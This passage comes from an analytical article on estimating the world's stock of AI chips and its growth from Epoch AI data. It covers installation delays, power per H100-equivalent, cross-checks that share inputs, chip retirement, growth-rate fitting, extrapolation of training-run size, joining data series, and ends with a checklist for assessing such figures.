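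The installation delay can explain the gap between the sales and site totals. If chip sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, the delivered stock reached about 49 million H100e by early December. The stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, so it would have passed 36 million about four months earlier. A four-month delay is plausible, since Epoch AI assumes a delay of 1.5 to 6 months. But Epoch derived the survey's coverage from its sales data, so this calculation largely reproduces Epoch's assumption about the delay.

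### Watts per H100e

Dividing the January figures gives about 670 watts per H100e. OpenAI's fleet comes to 1,090 watts, or 63% more. The January release, as Epoch AI stated at the time, left out the power overheads of servers and data centres. Adding them one at a time shows which one matters:

- chips alone: 10 GW ÷ 15 million ≈ 667 watts
- with servers and other computing equipment: 667 × 1.742 ≈ 1,160 watts
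- with cooling as well: 1,160 × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 1,390–1,630 watts

The difference between chip power and IT power more than accounts for the gap, exceeding it by about 70 watts. Cooling doesn't contribute to the gap if OpenAI's gigawatt figures measure IT power, as Epoch thinks they do.

The remaining 70 watts could come from chips that OpenAI doesn't use. An H20 is rated at 400 watts for only 0.15 H100e, or about 2,700 watts per H100e. In a quarterly table by Epoch AI, all chips sold up to late 2025 total 18.1 million H100e and 11.8 gigawatts, or 654 watts per H100e. Without H20s and Huawei's Ascends, the figure is 614 watts, or 1,070 watts after multiplying by 1.742 to include servers. That is 2% below OpenAI's figure, but the match is partly luck, because the 1.742 factor is for a GB200 rack and the equivalent for an H100 is about 2.1.

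The check is also weaker than it looks. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts were facility power, each of its about 1.25 million H100e would need 1,520 watts. That is within the range above for facility power, so the check succeeds whichever kind of power the figure measures. Epoch also derived OpenAI's chip count from NVIDIA's sales mix, so the result can hardly conflict with the sales data.

### Shared inputs

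If two estimates are proportional to the same input, an error in that input cancels out of their ratio. If Epoch's count of chips sold was 30% too high in January, the true figures would be 11.5 million H100e and 7.7 gigawatts, but the ratio would still be 667 watts per H100e. Agreement on watts per H100e therefore tests the chips' specifications but not how many chips exist.

| Comparison | Shared input | Value as a check on the number of chips |
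|---|---|---|
| World chip sales and world chip power | the count of chips sold | none |
| Site survey, scaled up, and world chip sales | the sales total, through the coverage estimate | almost none |
| Owners' combined fleets and world chip sales | the sales total | almost none |
| First Trainium2 estimate and the site survey | the chips at Amazon's two large sites | very little |
| OpenAI's fleet from power and from spending | the definition of OpenAI's compute | fairly good |
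| NVIDIA's sales from revenue and from packaging wafers | very little | good |

Checking an estimate against the data used to make it can hide errors. Epoch AI used sites in the survey to make its Trainium2 estimate, so the estimate fitted those sites well, yet Epoch later had to correct it. Epoch had at least ranked its estimates by reliability, and was most confident about NVIDIA and least confident about Amazon.

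News reports can make one estimate look like several. Tom's Hardware, The Decoder and the TOP500 organisers all give figures for world AI compute, but they all got them from Epoch AI, so together they count as one source.

When estimates really are separate, averaging them gives a more precise result. The usual method gives each estimate a weight of 1 ÷ (width of its range on a logarithmic scale)². For OpenAI at the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives:

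- from power: 1.74 million H100e, range 1.25–2.19 million, weight 64%
- from spending: 1.64 million H100e, range 1.14–2.41 million, weight 36%
- combined: about 1.70 million H100e, range 1.36–2.13 million

The top of the range is now 1.6 times the bottom, compared with 1.75 times for the power estimate alone. This narrower range assumes the errors are independent, which isn't quite true because both estimates leave out Microsoft's own OpenAI services.

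NVIDIA's annual report provides some separate evidence on OpenAI. It states that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of revenue in fiscal 2026 by renting from NVIDIA's customers. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's fleet grew by 1.36 million H100e in 2025, about a sixth of what NVIDIA sold that year. The filing gives no percentage, so it supports only the rough scale of that estimate.

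### From sales to installed stock

To turn sales into a running stock, an analyst adds up past sales, leaves out chips still awaiting installation and subtracts those that have failed or been retired:

running stock = sum over past quarters of (sales × share installed × share still working)

A constant installation delay lowers the running stock but not its growth rate, while a lengthening delay lowers both. If the delivered stock grows 2.7-fold in a year and the delay rises from one quarter to two, the running stock grows only 2.1-fold, because it gains nine months of growth instead of twelve. A shortage of electricity could cause such a slowdown even if chip factories filled every order.

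Chip failures have had little effect so far because the stock is young. Weighted by computing power, the average chip at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If 5% of chips had failed every year and nobody had replaced them, the stock would have been about 4% smaller.

The number of chips retired depends on how long they last, which Epoch AI estimates at three to six years. Its quarterly table lists sales of 0.28 million H100e in 2022, 1.29 million in 2023 and 5.31 million in 2024, which leaves about 13.1 million of the 20 million total for 2025. If chips last six years, all 20 million would still have been in use at the end of 2025, compared with 19.7 million if they last three years, because only the 2022 chips would have been retired.

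The choice matters much more once sales stop growing. In the table below, sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then stay at that level:

| End of year | Stock with six-year life, million H100e | Growth | Stock with three-year life, million H100e | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | – | 20 | – |
| 2026 | 53 | 2.6-fold | 51 | 2.6-fold |
| 2027 | 86 | 1.6-fold | 79 | 1.5-fold |
| 2028 | 118 | 1.4-fold | 98 | 1.3-fold |
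| 2029 | 150 | 1.3-fold | 98 | none |

By 2029, the stock is 50% larger if chips last six years than if they last three. In general, if sales grow g-fold every year and chips last L years, the share of all chips ever sold that still work is 1 − 1/g^L. At 2.5-fold growth, that is 94% for a three-year life and over 99% for a six-year life. At 1.2-fold growth, it is 42% and 67%. Epoch can therefore ignore retirements for now, but forecasts for the 2030s need to account for them.

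### Two growth rates

Constant growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI fitted such a line to the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022:

ln(quarterly sales) = a + b × time in years

The annual growth factor is e^b, and the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ b. The estimate was 3.3-fold growth a year, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, so b ≈ 1.19 and the doubling time is 0.58 years, or seven months. Epoch describes this as growth in "total available computing capacity", but the line was fitted to new sales, and the stock can grow at a different rate.

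The 2.5-fold figure that the TOP500 organisers cite also describes new capacity, but only since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* dates it to 29 October 2026 and gives a doubling time of nine months. In 2023, when NVIDIA's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, new capacity grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. A single trend line through 2022–2025 averages that surge with the slower growth since.

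The older table also shows the slowdown. Quarterly sales rose 5.9-fold from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023, but a line fitted only to the data from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 gives 2.7-fold growth a year. That is fairly close to the later estimate, so the two published rates are compatible, and the more recent one is the better starting point for a forecast. Epoch also sees signs of further slowing, though they are not statistically significant. This slowing may reflect a lull between chip generations, since the data include no NVIDIA revenue from Rubin yet.

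The 3.3-fold rate is sensitive to gaps in the data. NVIDIA's figures for the last quarter of 2025 covered less than a month, and AMD's were missing. Fitting the line to the table's quarterly totals in different ways gives:

- all makers, including the incomplete quarter: 3.4-fold
- all makers, without it: 3.9-fold
- NVIDIA alone, without it: 3.3-fold

The incomplete final quarter lowers the estimated growth rate, while the lack of data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei before 2024 raises it. Epoch considers the second effect minimal, saying these makers accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own table they account for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e sold that quarter, which is 25%, or about a fifth after correcting the Trainium2 count. The published growth rate of 3.3 is reasonable mainly because the two errors roughly cancel out and because NVIDIA's data give the same rate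 without the incomplete quarter.

### Three years ahead

Small differences in annual growth compound into large ones when extrapolated. The last column starts from about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's overview. The projection assumes that the largest run's length, utilisation and share of the world's compute stay constant.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Largest run after three years, FLOP |
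|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (TOP500's last half-year, annualised) | 8 years | 1.3-fold | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2.5-fold (new AI capacity since 2024) | 9 months | 16-fold | 8 × 10²⁷ |
| 3.3-fold (new AI capacity since 2022) | 7 months | 36-fold | 2 × 10²⁸ |

Anyone relying on the ranking would expect training runs to stay almost the same size. Using the higher of the other two rates instead of the lower more than doubles the forecast. The uncertainty within the 3.3-fold estimate changes it even more, since a range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold a year becomes 20-fold to 69-fold over three years.

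The last column also uses growth in sales to estimate growth in the stock, which is a good approximation here. If yearly sales grow 16-fold from 2025 to 2028, the stock grows 17-fold, and if sales grow 36-fold, it grows 34-fold.

Keeping the largest run's share constant is a much less realistic assumption. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 125-fold in three years at that rate. If a run like Grok 4's takes 100 days at 40% of 16-bit peak speed, it occupies about 146,000 H100s, around 1% of the chips delivered by mid-2025. With training compute growing fivefold a year and supply growing 2.5-fold, the share would double every year, reaching about 9% after three years and 74% after six. A single company could conceivably use 9% of the chips for one run, but not 74%, so the two trends can't both continue for long.

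For the next year or two, a developer's own plans may be a better guide to its growth than world supply. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold annually. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Because newer chips are more efficient, Epoch expects their compute to grow about fourfold that year.

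The size of single sites also matters if a run needs all its chips in one place. Epoch AI found that the compute record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with about 80,000 H100e. The 3.3-fold sales trend has the same doubling time, but it measures sales rather than the largest site and covers a different period.

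Electricity demand provides a rough test of any long extrapolation. At 2.5-fold growth, the chips sold in 2028 would amount to about 205 million H100e. At the efficiency of a GB200 rack, 826 watts per H100e, they would need 170 gigawatts of IT power, more than five times New York State's peak demand of about 31 gigawatts. At 3.3-fold growth, they would need 390 gigawatts. More efficient chips will reduce these numbers, but a forecaster who uses either growth rate should state how much more efficient the chips must become.

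### Joining an old series to a new one

Someone who wants one long curve may be tempted to use TOP500 data up to some year and chip sales after that. Switching directly from one to the other at the end of 2025 would make compute jump about 50-fold overnight. The usual remedy is to rescale the old series so that both have the same value on a chosen date:

rescaled old value = old value × (new series ÷ old series on the joining date)

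This works only if the ratio between the two series is stable while they overlap, and here it isn't. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* gives the list's total as 8.21 exaFLOP/s in June 2024 and 14.99 in November 2025. The table converts these totals into chip counts using Eagle's 39 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

| Date | TOP500 total, in H100s | AI chips delivered, H100e | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
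| June 2024 | 210,000 | 3.6 million | 17 |
| Late 2025 | 384,000 | 20 million | 52 |
| November 2026 | 502,000 | about 47 million (projected) | 94 |

If an analyst joined the two series by rescaling one to match the other in late 2025, the rescaled curve would show 11 million H100e for June 2024, three times the actual figure. It would also show compute growing 1.8-fold between those dates, when it actually grew more than fivefold. It is better to plot the series as separate lines on a logarithmic scale and calculate growth only within each one.

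Even a single series can contain a false jump. In Epoch's table, quarterly sales rise 73% from the end of 2023 to the start of 2024, but most of this comes from adding AMD, Amazon and Huawei. NVIDIA and Google alone, which are in the data for both quarters, grew 30%. To repair the series, the analyst can assume that the missing makers grew at the same rate:

- their sales in the first quarter of 2024: 232,000 H100e
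- estimated sales in the last quarter of 2023: 232,000 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 179,000 H100e
- corrected total for that quarter: 534,000 + 179,000 = 713,000 H100e

The 179,000 is a guess and should be marked as one in the published data. It is probably too high, since Amazon's and Huawei's newest chips were likely growing faster than NVIDIA's, but it is closer to the truth than the zero in the table.

Revisions can create false growth in the same way. Epoch's table from 28 January 2026 adds up to 18.1 million H100e, and the later total for 2025 is about 20 million:

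- table of 28 January: 18.1 million
- Trainium2 corrected from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million: −0.7 million
- the rest of the last quarter of 2025 and other changes: about +2.6 million

None of the 10% difference between the January total and the later one is growth after 2025. An analyst who took the first as the stock in January and the second as the stock in the spring would mistake the difference for growth between those dates.

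Whoever maintains such a series should date every release, keep old versions available, recalculate all past quarters whenever the method changes, and apply corrections to every chart that uses the data. A short note should separate new data from corrections, as in the list above. Epoch AI does some of this well, since its methodology still reports the original Trainium2 estimate and the size of the error. But the table behind the 3.3-fold trend kept the old numbers and a note expressing relative confidence that Amazon had shipped more than 2 million chips.

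### A checklist for someone else's figure

- **Quantity:** Find out whether the figure covers chips sold in a period, delivered so far or running, and whether it counts them by owner, location or user.
- **Date:** Look for the last quarter of data. The publication date can be months later.
- **Unit:** Check the number format and whether speeds are dense or sparse. For power, check whether the figure covers chips, IT equipment or the whole facility.
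- **Coverage:** List the makers, countries and sites that are missing, and check whether the list changed during the period.
- **Origin:** Trace the figure to whoever first calculated it, and count all later repetitions as one source.
- **Checks:** For each supporting estimate, identify the inputs it shares with the main one.
- **Growth:** Establish whether the rate describes sales or stock, which years it covers and whether the first and last quarters are complete.
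- **Range:** Extrapolate from both ends of the range as well as from the middle.
- **Plausibility:** Convert the result into dollars and gigawatts, and compare these with what chip companies earn and what the grid can supply.
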